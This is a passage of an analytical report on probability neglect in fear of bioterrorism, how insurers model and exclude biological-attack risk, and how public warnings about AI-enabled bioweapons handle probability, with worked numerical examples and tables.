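The difference may be due to ease of calculation rather than fear. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, point out that a sum of money is already a number, so people can easily combine it with a probability, whereas there is no obvious way to multiply insomnia by 10 percent. *Money does not stink* describes an experiment with real outcomes, in which people were less sensitive to probability when gambling with unpleasant smells than with money. The effect is therefore not limited to imaginary choices, but the experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because a smell is both unpleasant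 and hard to express as a number.

People also have trouble with small probabilities when nothing frightening is involved. Sunstein describes research by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues, who found that people would pay about the same for insurance against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. Each person saw only one of the three figures, and "one in a million" means little without something to compare it with. Most people would surely notice the difference if they saw all three. But in other studies people saw several probabilities at once, and one group would still pay only 20 percent more for a risk reduction three times as large.

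The explanations suggest different remedies. If people find the numbers hard to use, a health department can help by comparing the chance of an attack with familiar dangers. If fear makes people ignore the numbers, the same comparison may achieve much less. In a study of nuclear waste and radon, a natural radioactive gas, people's outrage about the waste affected their response about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. After researchers explained how the risks compared with ordinary ones, outrage still had nearly the effect of a 2,000-fold difference.

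### The arsenic studies

Sunstein asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk caused by arsenic in drinking water. Some students read about a risk of 1 in a million and others about 1 in 100,000. To test the role of fear, he gave half the groups a plain description of the cancer and told the others it was "very gruesome and intensely painful". Zeckhauser and Sunstein later repeated the study with 67 students at Harvard. The table gives the average answers, with medians in brackets.

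| Students and description | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 | Increase in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, plain | $71 ($25) | $194 ($100) | 2.7 times |
| Chicago, vivid | $133 ($100) | $241 ($100) | 1.8 times |
| Harvard, plain | $59 ($25) | $241 ($100) | 4.1 times |
| Harvard, vivid | $211 ($200) | $250 ($100) | 1.2 times |

In all four rows, the average payment rose much less than tenfold when the risk was ten times as large, and in both places the increase was smaller with the vivid description. At Chicago, the difference between the two descriptions was not statistically significant. Zeckhauser and Sunstein call the Chicago sample too small for firm conclusions, but they treat the Harvard results as support for their hypotheses even though the Harvard sample was smaller, with 13 to 20 students in each group. They also write that the Harvard students who read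 the vivid description would pay more to remove the smaller risk, but this is true only of the median payment.

The answer sheet may have produced some of the effect. Students had to tick one of seven amounts, from $0 to "$800 or more". A student who would pay $100 to remove the smaller risk could not answer $1,000 for the larger one. The vivid description raised payments for the smaller risk, which left students less room to choose a higher amount for the larger one. These studies are consistent with the idea that fear reduces attention to probability, but they are too small and too crude to establish it.

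### Fear outside the laboratory

Sunstein quotes a newspaper report from 2 October 2001 that described Americans buying gas masks, asking doctors for vaccinations against exotic diseases and filling prescriptions for Cipro, an antibiotic used against anthrax. Officials had not yet announced the first case from the anthrax letters, but the aircraft attacks of 11 September had already led people to imagine a biological attack.

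It is hard to tell from such behaviour whether people were neglecting probability, because they may instead have believed that an attack was likely. People often judge how common something is by how easily they can remember or picture an example, a shortcut called the *availability heuristic*. This shortcut raises their estimate of the probability, whereas in probability neglect the estimate hardly matters. A woman who buys Cipro because she thinks there is a 20 percent chance of an attack in her city has misjudged the odds. If she thinks the chance is one in a million and buys it anyway, she may be neglecting probability.

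Precautions taken out of fear can be dangerous. Pachur and colleagues cite the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's example of people who drove after September 11 rather than risk flying. Driving is much riskier than flying, so anyone who switched for a long journey probably increased their chance of dying. The number of people who died as a result is much harder to estimate. About 42,000 people a year died on American roads at the time, so an ordinary 2 percent change from one year to the next would be more than 800 deaths. An analyst would also have to work out how many of the extra drivers would otherwise have flown and how many would have stayed at home.

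Zeckhauser and Sunstein's second example is from October 2002, when two snipers were shooting people around Washington. Some residents drove long distances into Virginia to buy petrol, which was almost certainly more dangerous than using a local station.

### Experts are not immune

Specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear terrorism may not reliably correct the public's mistakes, because they disagree with each other even though they work from the same small set of cases. Leitenberg and Mueller are optimists, Graham Allison is a pessimist, and others, including Stern, are in between. With so few attacks to learn from, general impressions can strongly influence their estimates.

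A vivid story can raise people's estimate of a threat's probability. In 1998 President Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, Richard Preston's thriller about a terrorist who releases an engineered virus in New York, and asked officials whether such an attack was plausible. A thriller's details make its plot easier to picture and so more believable, but each detail makes the complete story less likely, just as each added step in an event tree lowers the probability at the end of the path.

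A lack of past attacks can lower people's estimates of the risk. People who live on flood plains are much less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood, and the share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply after an earthquake, then declines as memories fade. Specialists can make the same mistake about events with no precedent. In October 2001 health officials initially assumed that sealed letters posed little danger to the people who sorted them, and two workers at a Washington postal centre died.

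Ignoring a small risk can be reasonable for one person but not for a government. As Sunstein notes, few people should spend time worrying about a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, but if 200 million people face it, about 400 of them will die.

On average, national security officials seem to err towards alarm. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgments by 1,894 officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Most were overconfident, in that they were wrong too often when they felt nearly certain, and they were especially prone to judging false statements to be true. These officials had good reasons to be accurate, so high answers like those in the Lugar survey may reflect an ordinary human failing rather than the self-interest Bialik suggested. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. However, the study measured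 judgment in general, so we cannot use it to decide how far to lower any particular estimate of the likelihood of a biological attack.

The economist W. Kip Viscusi gave people one reassuring and one alarming account of a risk, and found that they treated the alarming one as more informative whether it came from industry or government. Part of this response may be rational, although Sunstein calls it irrational. If one trusted expert puts a risk at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in a million, the average is about 1 in 2,000, which is half the higher estimate but about 500 times the lower one. People would be making a mistake only if they gave the first expert more weight just because that estimate is more frightening.

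### What a count of deaths leaves out

Some scholars argue that the public has a "rival rationality" and is not making a mistake. They say ordinary people care about things that a count of deaths omits, including whether victims accepted the risk, whether they could control it, and whether it falls unfairly on some people. People plausibly also care whether the harm is deliberate. A murder and a fatal accident each kill one person, but most people think the murder is worse, even if the murderer never kills again.

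Sunstein agrees that governments should take special account of painful deaths and of risks concentrated among the poor, but he thinks probability neglect explains much of the public's greater concern about terrorism.

The two explanations make different predictions. Someone who thinks a death from terrorism is three times as bad as a death on the road should pay three times as much to prevent it as to prevent an equally likely road death, whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. A special dislike of terrorism should therefore raise both payments in the same proportion. Such a dislike cannot easily explain why people would pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a shock and only $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance.

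The value of peace of mind could explain it. In experiments where people waited for a possible shock, their bodies reacted more strongly when they expected a more intense one, but the probability made no difference. If waiting is as unpleasant with a 1 percent chance of a shock as with a 99 percent chance, paying $7 to avoid the wait may be sensible. Zeckhauser and Sunstein raise a similar possibility about outrage, that people may want compensation for being wronged, however small the danger.

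Flight insurance is a clearer case of error. People asked about cover against losses from terrorism said they would pay more than people asked about cover against losses from any cause. The second policy includes everything in the first. Even a special horror of terrorism cannot make the first worth more, so the word itself must have affected the answers.

Fear also has real consequences that a government cannot dismiss. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, set out to explain why risks that experts consider minor can still do substantial damage to society and the economy. An estimate that counted only deaths would have missed most of the harm the anthrax letters did.

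If disruption counts as harm, a measure that only reassures people has some value. Zeckhauser and Sunstein compare airport screening with mounted police, whose horses' hooves reassure people at night even though patrol cars may be better at catching criminals. But this argument can justify almost any popular precaution, whether or not it protects anyone. It also gives officials a reason to calm exaggerated fears, which may be cheaper than spending billions on precautions.

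Officials have their own reasons to follow public fear. In experiments on counterterrorism budgets, people's priorities depended on how severe and upsetting an attack would be, and hardly on its likelihood unless the researchers drew attention to it. When people imagined that an attack had already happened, drawing attention to its likelihood did not change how much they blamed the government. An official who spends according to probability may save more lives and still lose their job if an unlikely attack happens.

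### Explaining a fear and refuting it

None of this research can show that a particular fear is mistaken. Someone may fear an engineered virus because of a thriller, and the virus may still be a serious threat. Slovic's work could explain why people would dread such a weapon even if it had killed millions, since they would have the same reasons to see it as uncontrollable and catastrophic. Judging whether they fear it too much requires an independent estimate of the danger, which psychology does not supply.

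Likewise, a sceptic who thinks an attack unlikely only because there has never been a large one may still be right. Optimists and pessimists can each explain the other's opinion as a bias, but this does not show how many groups are trying to obtain biological weapons or how often they fail.

People who bought Cipro in late September 2001 had very little evidence of a biological attack. Although the first anthrax letters had already been mailed, so few people developed anthrax that almost no one who stocked up on the drug needed it.

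## How insurers price and exclude biological terrorism

An insurer that sells cover against biological attack has to set a price, which requires an estimate of how often it will have to pay. Insurance is therefore a good test of whether anyone can put a usable probability on such an attack. Modelling firms sell insurers probability estimates, but most American insurers that are free to refuse the cover do so.

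### From a list of attacks to a premium

Insurers price the risk of hurricanes, earthquakes and terrorism with computer programs called *catastrophe models*. A model starts with a catalogue of possible events, such as a bomb of a certain size at a certain building, and gives each event a yearly frequency. It then estimates the damage each event would do to the people and buildings the company insures, and applies policy terms, such as limits and exclusions, to calculate how much the insurer would pay.

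Suppose an invented insurer has a catalogue of only four events.

| Event | Yearly probability | Insurer's loss | Chance of losing at least this much in a year | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck bomb | 1 in 50 | $100 million | 2.555% | $2 million |
| Aircraft attack | 1 in 200 | $1 billion | 0.555% | $5 million |
| Anthrax attack | 1 in 2,000 | $10 billion | 0.055% | $5 million |
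| Nuclear explosion | 1 in 20,000 | $100 billion | 0.005% | $5 million |

The fourth column is a running total of the probabilities, starting from the bottom row, and assumes at most one attack a year. Plotting these totals against the size of the loss gives the kind of exceedance probability curve the National Research Council described. Insurers often take the reciprocal of the probability and call it a *return period*, so a loss with a 0.555 percent chance each year is called a 180-year loss, even though it could happen next year.

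The average yearly loss is the area under the curve. This insurer has a 2.555 percent chance of losing the first $100 million, a 0.555 percent chance of losing the next $900 million, a 0.055 percent chance for the next $9 billion and a 0.005 percent chance for the last $90 billion. Multiplying each amount by its chance and adding the results gives $17 million, the same as the total of the last column. Premiums have to cover at least that much, plus expenses and a charge for the risk of a terrible year.

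If the anthrax attack were ten times as likely, the insurer's average loss would rise from $17 million to $62 million. If the insurer instead excluded biological and nuclear attacks, its average loss would fall to $7 million and its largest possible loss would fall from $100 billion to $1 billion.

### Where the attack rates come from

Modellers can draw on records of hundreds of hurricanes and thousands of tornadoes, but the American Academy of Actuaries (2006) told a presidential working group that they had only one observation of catastrophic terrorism in the United States. They therefore have to rely on experts for most of their estimates of how often attacks will occur.

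Terrorism risk modellers have used the Delphi method, in which experts give their estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Meeting Terror Risk Modeling Challenge* (2002), the experts have to supply the number of attacks per year, the type of target, the weapon and the particular target. The modelling firm AIR, now part of Verisk, still used the method more than a decade later. AIR Worldwide (2016) reports that its panel of veterans of the FBI, the CIA and other agencies worked through the steps of a successful plot, much as in an event tree, and that its model included biological weapons.

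Insurance Journal (2002) reported at the launch that AIR's rival RMS, now part of Moody's, had built its model on game theory, though RMS also consulted senior officials. In a later RMS white paper, *Quantifying U.S. Terrorism Risk*, terrorists try to do as much damage as they can with the weapons that are easiest to get, while the police try to stop them. Attackers' choices therefore follow from their aims, which is closer to what the National Research Council wanted than the government's 2006 event tree was.

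RMS estimates the yearly rate of attacks by counting the plots that ended in terrorism convictions, about thirty in the decade after September 11, and adding the few that the police missed. It also assumes that large plots are more likely to be discovered. If each conspirator had a 20 percent chance of giving the plot away, for example, a lone attacker would escape detection 80 percent of the time and a group of ten only 11 percent of the time. RMS concludes that the rate is "quite narrowly bounded".

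This is a reasonable way to estimate the rate of bombings, but few of those plots involved a biological weapon. The Justice Department blamed the anthrax letters on one scientist with a laboratory, and we can learn little about people like that by counting convicted conspirators. Of the more than 90,000 attacks that RMS simulates, 47,000 use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That number depends on how many combinations of weapon, place and weather the firm chose to model, so it doesn't measure how likely such attacks are.

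Experts also disagree about how often terrorist attacks of any kind will happen. GAO's *Terrorism Insurance* (2008) reports that one modelling firm expected 0.6 attacks a year, while a large insurer expected one every eight years, about a fifth as many. Mitchell and Silke (2023), in *Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models*, found almost no academic research on how well the commercial models work, and reported that the three main ones had barely changed since their release.

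The Academy trusted comparisons between places more. In RMS's model, New York accounts for 41 percent of the country's expected loss from terrorism and Chicago for 15 percent. Such shares help an insurer decide where to limit its business, but like those in the government's 2006 assessment, they do not show the size of the total risk, which the insurer needs to set a premium.

### Asking only what could be lost

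An insurer can also estimate losses without estimating the rate of attacks. In a *deterministic scenario*, analysts assume that a particular attack has happened and estimate what it would cost. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has its members do this for a set of "realistic disaster scenarios", which have included a large bomb in Manhattan. Insurers also estimate their *probable maximum loss*, the largest loss they think they need to be ready for. Despite the name, people often quote it without a probability.

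The Academy used AIR's model to estimate insured losses from three attacks in each of four cities. Two of the attacks involve chemical, nuclear, biological or radiological (CNBR) weapons.

| City | Large CNBR attack | Medium CNBR attack | Truck bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | $778.1 billion | $446.5 billion | $11.8 billion |
| Washington | $196.8 billion | $106.2 billion | $5.5 billion |
| San Francisco | $171.2 billion | $92.2 billion | $8.8 billion |
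| Des Moines | $42.3 billion | $27.3 billion | $3.0 billion |

About $696 billion of the largest loss would fall on property and casualty insurers, whose combined capital was $414 billion. The Academy called this "not a worst case – simply a very bad case". RMS estimated insured losses of $118 billion to $501 billion for three anthrax attacks of different sizes on New York, and of $44 billion and $216 billion for two on Philadelphia.

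The Academy's table gives no probabilities, but an insurer hardly needs them to limit its exposure. If a company with $5 billion of capital learns that one attack on a city would cost it $10 billion, it can sell fewer policies there, whether the odds are 1 in 500 or 1 in 50,000. This is worst-case reasoning, and it comes close to meeting Gardiner's condition that people care little about what they forgo, because the company gives up only some business.

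Unlike an insurer, a government cannot avoid the risk to people in New York by declining to cover them. An official who cites the $778 billion figure as a reason to spend money on prevention needs to know the probability of such a loss, which the insurer did not need.

### Who has cover

GAO interviewed more than 100 people in the industry in 2008 and found that most commercial property insurers excluded nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks. Owners of large buildings generally had no cover for them. A developer in Washington was quoted a price for it that was five times the total cost of its existing property insurance. Fewer than 15 percent of corporate risk managers in one survey had the cover. Mortgage lenders often insist on terrorism insurance, but they did not ask for this kind because it was so hard for borrowers to get.

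Some insurers could not exclude biological attacks. State laws generally require workers' compensation insurers, who pay for injuries and deaths at work, to cover every cause, and most state regulators that GAO interviewed did not let life and health insurers exclude these attacks either. These rules matter a great deal for biological weapons, which harm people more than buildings. In the Academy's scenario of a large attack on New York, workers' compensation accounts for $484 billion of the loss, more than all other kinds of insurance combined.

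Regulators in at least 37 states let workers' compensation insurers add a terrorism surcharge, on average about one cent per $100 of payroll, or $5 a year for a worker who earns $50,000. If a death cost the insurer $500,000, that would pay for a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000. But the surcharge is generally the same throughout a state and covers bombs as well as germs, so nobody can infer from it how likely insurers think a biological attack is.

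Insurers and some regulators told GAO that the surcharge probably would not cover the potential losses. Almost any premium falls short in the year of a disaster, as when a family has paid $1,000 to insure a $300,000 house that is destroyed. A more informative test is whether the surcharge covers the *expected* loss and the cost of keeping enough capital to pay claims.

### Why insurers refuse

Ordinary insurance works because losses are mostly independent. If 10,000 houses each have a 1 percent chance of burning down in a year, and each fire costs the insurer $200,000, it can expect about 100 fires and $20 million in claims, and will almost never see more than 140 fires. If there is instead a 1 percent chance each year of a single attack that ruins all 10,000 houses, the average annual loss is still $20 million, but the insurer owes $2 billion in the year of the attack.

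To limit their losses from bombs, insurers typically add up everything they cover within 250 metres of a point and avoid covering too much in any one circle, according to Mitchell and Silke. This would help little against a cloud of anthrax and not at all against smallpox, since an infected traveller could carry the disease to customers anywhere in the country.

Capital is probably the larger obstacle. The hypothetical insurer expects to lose an average of $5 million a year to anthrax, but it would need $10 billion on hand to be sure of paying the claim. If investors wanted an extra 5 percent a year to put that money at risk, the capital would cost $500 million a year, a hundred times the expected loss. The insurer could spread this cost by using the same capital to back other policies, but only ones that the attack would not also hit.

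Insurers are also unsure of the probability itself. Gordon Woo, who helped build the RMS model, told Congress in *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA* (Woo, 2005) that insurers are more hesitant to commit capital when they have less confidence in the estimate of the risk. They could charge more to cover the uncertainty, but owners may not accept the price. Suppose the insurer of a $100 million building fears that the yearly chance of total loss is 1 in 1,000, while the owner thinks it is 1 in 100,000. The insurer needs at least $100,000 a year and the owner thinks the cover is worth about $1,000, so they make no deal, even though both consider an attack very unlikely.

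### Governments as insurers of last resort

After September 11, reinsurers (the companies that insure insurers) almost entirely stopped covering terrorism. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires commercial insurers to offer terrorism cover. After an attack that the government certifies, the Treasury shares the cost. Each insurer first pays a deductible of 20 percent of its previous year's premiums. The Treasury then pays 80 percent of the rest, down from 85 percent under the 2008 terms. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $5 billion in claims would pay $1.16 billion and the Treasury $3.84 billion.

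GAO's *Terrorism Insurance* (2006) explains that the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act applies to attacks with any weapon, but only if the policy covers that type of loss. Insurers must offer terrorism cover on the same terms as their other cover, so an insurer that excludes contamination whatever its cause can exclude contamination from terrorism too. After a large anthrax attack, the Treasury would help pay for workers who fell ill, but perhaps not for offices closed by contamination. Life insurers got no federal help.

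Combined payments by insurers and the Treasury are capped at $100 billion a year. In the Academy's worst scenario, commercial property, workers' compensation and liability losses total $656 billion, more than six times the cap.

In 2007 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required insurers to offer coverage for biological and nuclear attacks, with a deductible of 3.5 percent instead of 20 percent, but the final law left this out. A RAND study cited by GAO found that such a requirement might save the government money, since Congress would probably compensate uninsured victims anyway. Some people in the industry warned that it would drive some insurers out of the market. They also doubted that the government could set a fair premium if it took on the whole risk, since it would face the same pricing problem that insurers face.

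The federal terrorism insurance programme was due to expire at the end of 2027. *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that on 8 December 2026 the House passed the Senate's bill to extend it to 2034 and sent it to President Trump to sign. Jimi Grande, a lobbyist for mutual insurers, welcomed the vote, saying "we can't insure what we can't know or predict". Workers' compensation insurers have covered biological attacks for years because the law requires them to, so his claim is too strong. *House Passes Congressman Flood's Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (2026), a statement from the office of Congressman Flood, who sponsored an earlier version, adds that the programme has never had to pay a claim. That is weak evidence about whether the programme is needed, because the events it covers are so rare.

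Britain set up its scheme, Pool Re, in 1993. The year before, an IRA bomb in the City of London had caused about £800 million of damage, and within months the main European reinsurers announced that they would stop covering terrorism. Insurers pay premiums into the pool in advance, and the government provides funds if the pool runs out of money. The American programme charges insurers nothing in advance and recovers some of its costs after an attack. Pool Re extended its cover to chemical, biological and nuclear attacks in the early 2000s, so British businesses could get protection that American businesses usually could not. Because the pool sells this as part of general terrorism cover, one cannot infer a probability of biological attack from its premiums either.

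### What an exclusion reveals

Reinsurers stopped covering terrorism in Britain during a bombing campaign that had just caused them large losses. American property insurers exclude biological attacks, although such attacks have cost them very little. RMS calls the modelled frequency of the most severe attacks "extremely low" and reports in the same paper that policies almost always exclude them. Insurers may therefore exclude a risk because it is common, because it is rare but ruinous, or because they cannot tell which. The exclusion alone is not evidence that an attack is likely or that experts have dismissed the danger.

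Many American insurers would rely on old pollution exclusions to avoid paying for a biological attack. These clauses were written for substances such as asbestos and pesticides, not terrorism. New York's insurance department did not think "pollutants" included biological agents used in an attack, so a court might make the insurers pay.

Insurers have also begun to exclude artificial intelligence. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, the Verisk business that drafts standard policy wording in the United States, introduced optional clauses that let insurers drop liability cover for injury or damage arising from generative AI. The clauses do not single out biological weapons, but an insurer could try to use one if the victims of a biological attack sued a company whose chatbot had helped the attacker. As with pollution, excluding AI does not show that insurers think it makes biological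 attacks likely.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making AI companies pay for risks too large to insure. Because no company could compensate the victims of a catastrophe, courts would award extra damages in smaller AI accidents, in proportion to the risk of uninsurable disaster that the same conduct created. To set the amount, a court would have to estimate how likely that disaster had been. Insurers have mostly avoided having to make such estimates.

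## Warnings about AI and biological weapons: possibility, date or probability?

People who warn the public about AI and biological weapons have mostly avoided estimating probabilities too. None of the eight warnings discussed here gives a number for the chance of an attack. Some give a time frame, some describe the capabilities a model would need, and some state only that something terrible could happen.

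### What the warnings claim

In the spring of 2023, three groups of three or four MIT students and instructors without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified". But they wrote that chatbots "cannot yet" guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, mainly because little is publicly known about which viruses could start one. Their forecast therefore depends on a future discovery in virology, and they didn't say when to expect it.

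A month later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned a US Senate subcommittee of "a substantial risk" that within two to three years AI systems would "be able to fill in all the missing pieces" in the production of a biological weapon (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, 2023).

In February 2025, OpenAI wrote in its *Deep Research System Card*, a safety report on a new research tool, that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. It expected them to reach that level "in the near future". That July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with extra safeguards, as if the model had reached that level, but conceded that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model had done so.

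Those four warnings are about what a model can do. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that Fortune (2026) dates to late January 2026, Amodei also predicted how people would act. He wrote that if many malicious people get an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it".

Several warnings from the autumn of 2026 are vaguer. Chivers (2026), in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, quotes a Google DeepMind researcher as saying that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, calls for layered defences before the danger becomes "undeniably advanced—or worse, demonstrably effective". According to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026), Ken McCallum, head of the British security service MI5, warned that AI could "change the stakes" on biological weapons.

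The last column of the table asks whether the advice would still make sense if an attack were a hundred times less likely.

| Warning | Probability | Date | Conditional on a capability? | Does the advice survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, June 2023 | None | None | Yes, and on a discovery in virology | Testing models, probably; removing research papers from their training data, doubtful |
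| Amodei, July 2023 | "Substantial risk" | Two to three years | Predicts one, if safeguards are missing | Research on testing, yes; slowing AI down, no |
| OpenAI, February 2025 | None | "Near future" | Predicts one | Better tests, yes; safeguards, depends on cost |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | None | None | Yes, one the company could not rule out | Depends on the cost of the safeguards |
| Amodei, January 2026 | "Serious risk" | "A few years" | Yes | Transparency laws, probably; blocking software, depends on cost |
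| DeepMind researcher in Chivers, September 2026 | None | None | No | Gives no advice |
| Guerra, September 2026 | None | None | No, wants action before proof | Cheap defences only |
| McCallum in CNA, October 2026 | None | None | No | Studying the threat, yes |

Even a fairly cheap safeguard can fail this test. Amodei reports that software for detecting and blocking weapons-related answers adds close to 5 percent to the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year running its models, so that the software costs $500 million, and the attack it guards against would kill a million people. At $7 million a life, the software is worth buying if it lowers the yearly chance of that attack by at least 1 in 14,000. A reduction of 1 in 100,000 would be too small here, but it would be enough if the attack would kill ten million people.

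Other advice has greater drawbacks. In 2023 Amodei told the senators that rigorous testing might substantially slow the development of AI, and that this "may be a necessary outcome". He also expected AI to speed up treatments for cancer, so a long delay could lead to many deaths. Nobody can judge whether the delay would be worth it without some idea of how likely an attack is.

Soice and colleagues wanted developers to remove the most dangerous publications, less than 1 percent of the biomedical literature, from the data they use to train models. They accepted that this would make models less useful for research in the affected fields, but dismissed the loss as distant and theoretical. This held the benefits of AI to a stricter standard than its dangers, because the pandemic they wanted to prevent was also theoretical.

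### The Senate forecast, three years on

Of the eight warnings, only Amodei's testimony has a definite deadline, and that deadline has passed. He spoke on 25 July 2023, so his window of two to three years ran from July 2025 to July 2026.

He started from a six-month study in which Anthropic and biosecurity experts examined whether models could supply knowledge that people cannot find through Google or in textbooks. The models of 2023 could fill in some of the difficult steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He predicted a substantial risk that later models would fill in all of them, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". He said this could greatly increase the number of people technically able to carry out a large attack, but he did not predict that one would happen.

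The condition about guardrails was easy to lose. The sentence about missing pieces does not mention them in the spoken version quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*. At the same hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that several witnesses expected some of the worst biological dangers to appear in two years, or perhaps sooner, according to The Washington Times (2023). A forecast about what models without guardrails could do had begun to sound like a forecast of harm. The lack of an attack has no bearing on what Amodei wrote, though anyone who remembers Blumenthal's version may count it as a failed prediction.

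He based the forecast on a trend. By his figures, the number of chips used to train a model was growing two to five times a year, the speed of chips was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or about 180 to 8,000 times over three years. But they measure what goes into a model, and he offered no similar trend for biological skill. The study might have filled this gap, but he described it to the public only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators private briefings. There are good reasons to keep such findings secret, but doing so prevents outsiders from checking them.

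The evidence since then mostly supports him on the direction of progress. Amodei says that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements showed models "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. OpenAI had reached a similar judgement about its own models by then, with the caveat about definitive evidence. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that leading models had passed its expert benchmark on open-ended biology questions, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

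There is much less evidence that models can fill in *all* the missing pieces. The same institute found that they still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish, and cautioned that results from controlled tests may not carry over to real work. Halfway through the window, Amodei thought that models without safeguards were "likely now approaching" the point where they could take someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not biology, through the whole process. Elsewhere in the essay he says that they may already have the necessary knowledge, but he does not claim in either place that the forecast had come true.

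Safeguards also make the verdict harder to reach. Anthropic and some other companies added them, so testing what their models could do would require removing the safeguards, which outsiders can rarely do. Other companies had not added blocking software by January 2026, so their models came closer to meeting the condition.

"Substantial risk" is not a number, so even a clear failure would not have refuted him. If he meant 30 percent, he thought the full capability would probably not arrive. The record still helps compare him with the sceptics of 2023 who said that chatbots added nothing to a Google search. Two years later a company measured a doubling of success rates, which would not have surprised him but which the sceptics would hardly have expected.

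### It only has to happen once

Amodei's 2026 essay contains the fullest version of the possibility-based argument about AI. He attributes the rarity of biological attacks to a mismatch between ability and motive. Someone capable of releasing a plague is probably a highly trained scientist with a stable personality, a promising career and a lot to lose, while the people who most want to kill strangers usually lack the discipline and skill. He argues that AI could change this by giving a disturbed loner the ability of a virologist. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) has the same basic premise, that language models could make existing capabilities accessible to more people.

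Amodei then argues that sooner or later someone will probably want to kill as many people as possible, and that even if this wish is extremely rare, "it only has to materialize once". A contagious agent spreads by itself, while detection, vaccines and treatment take organisation and time, so much of the damage would be done before anyone could respond. Because deaths are irreversible, society has to act before the first attack.

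The table separates the premises that need a number from those that do not.

| Premise | Does it need a number? |
|---|---|
| AI gives more people the ability to make a contagious weapon | Yes: how many people, and how often would they succeed? |
| Some of them will want to use it | Yes: how many would try in a given year? |
| One success is enough for a catastrophe | No, if the agent is contagious enough |
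| The harm is irreversible | No, but the size of the harm matters when comparing it with costs |
| Safeguards on AI would prevent it | Yes: what share of attempts would they stop? |

The convincing premises in these warnings need no numbers, but they can't be used to work out how much to spend. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 30,000 people have the skills and materials to make a biological weapon. Suppose that figure is right today and each of them has a 1 in 100 million chance per year of carrying out an attack. The yearly risk is then 0.03 percent. Now suppose AI gives the same ability to 3 million more people, each ten times as likely to use it because they have not been selected for stable careers and personalities. The yearly risk rises to about 26 percent, nearly 900 times what it was, although the number of capable people is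 only about 100 times larger.

Martin Rees had earlier worried about the growing number of capable people. Amodei adds that those who newly gain the capability may be more dangerous, on average, than the experts who already have it.

One more assumption can remove most of the increase. Amodei grants that making a weapon could take months even with an AI's help, and that most disturbed people may not have the patience. If only one newcomer in a hundred is patient enough, the yearly risk falls to about 0.3 percent. He says the best objection to his view is the gap between what models make possible and what bad actors do. Killers may also avoid germs because they could infect themselves, cannot easily choose their victims, and may prefer attacks that look like military action.

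He answers that this is "very flimsy protection to rely on", since motives can change and terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers have put great time and effort into their plans. Aum Shinrikyo is a better example for his argument, because the cult worked for a long time to make biological weapons but lacked the skill, which an AI system might supply. But one such group in several decades is some evidence that the motive rarely arises.

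The measured uplift does not establish the probability of an attack either, because the effect of doubling or tripling a chance of success depends on the original chance. Suppose a group like Aum makes a serious attempt once every twenty years and has a 1 in 100 chance of success. The yearly risk is 0.05 percent, and tripling the chance of success raises it to 0.15 percent. If the original chance was 1 in 10,000, the tripled risk is only 0.0015 percent a year. AI might also lead more people to try, which a study of how well volunteers perform a task cannot detect.

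The essay reasons partly from probability. Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but over a few years he sees "a serious risk of a major attack", which is a rough judgement of probability. He comes closer to worst-case reasoning when he discusses mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which in the worst case could destroy all life on Earth. He says that such risks are obscure and may seem unlikely, but that their consequences are large enough to make them a first-class concern, an argument that would hold at almost any probability.

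### Weak evidence and old obstacles

Peppin and colleagues reviewed the published evidence at the end of 2024 and found that it did not support popular fears. They pointed out that the MIT exercise had no comparison group, so nobody could tell what the students would have learned from an ordinary internet search. Soice and colleagues had admitted that it was a classroom exercise, not a rigorous experiment.

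Later studies compared people who had a language model and the internet with people who had only the internet. In a study of 45 people by the research organisation RAND, the attack plans of those randomly given a language model did not score significantly higher than the others'. OpenAI tested 100 people, half of them with doctorates in biology, and also found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not fully report its methods or whether the result was significant.

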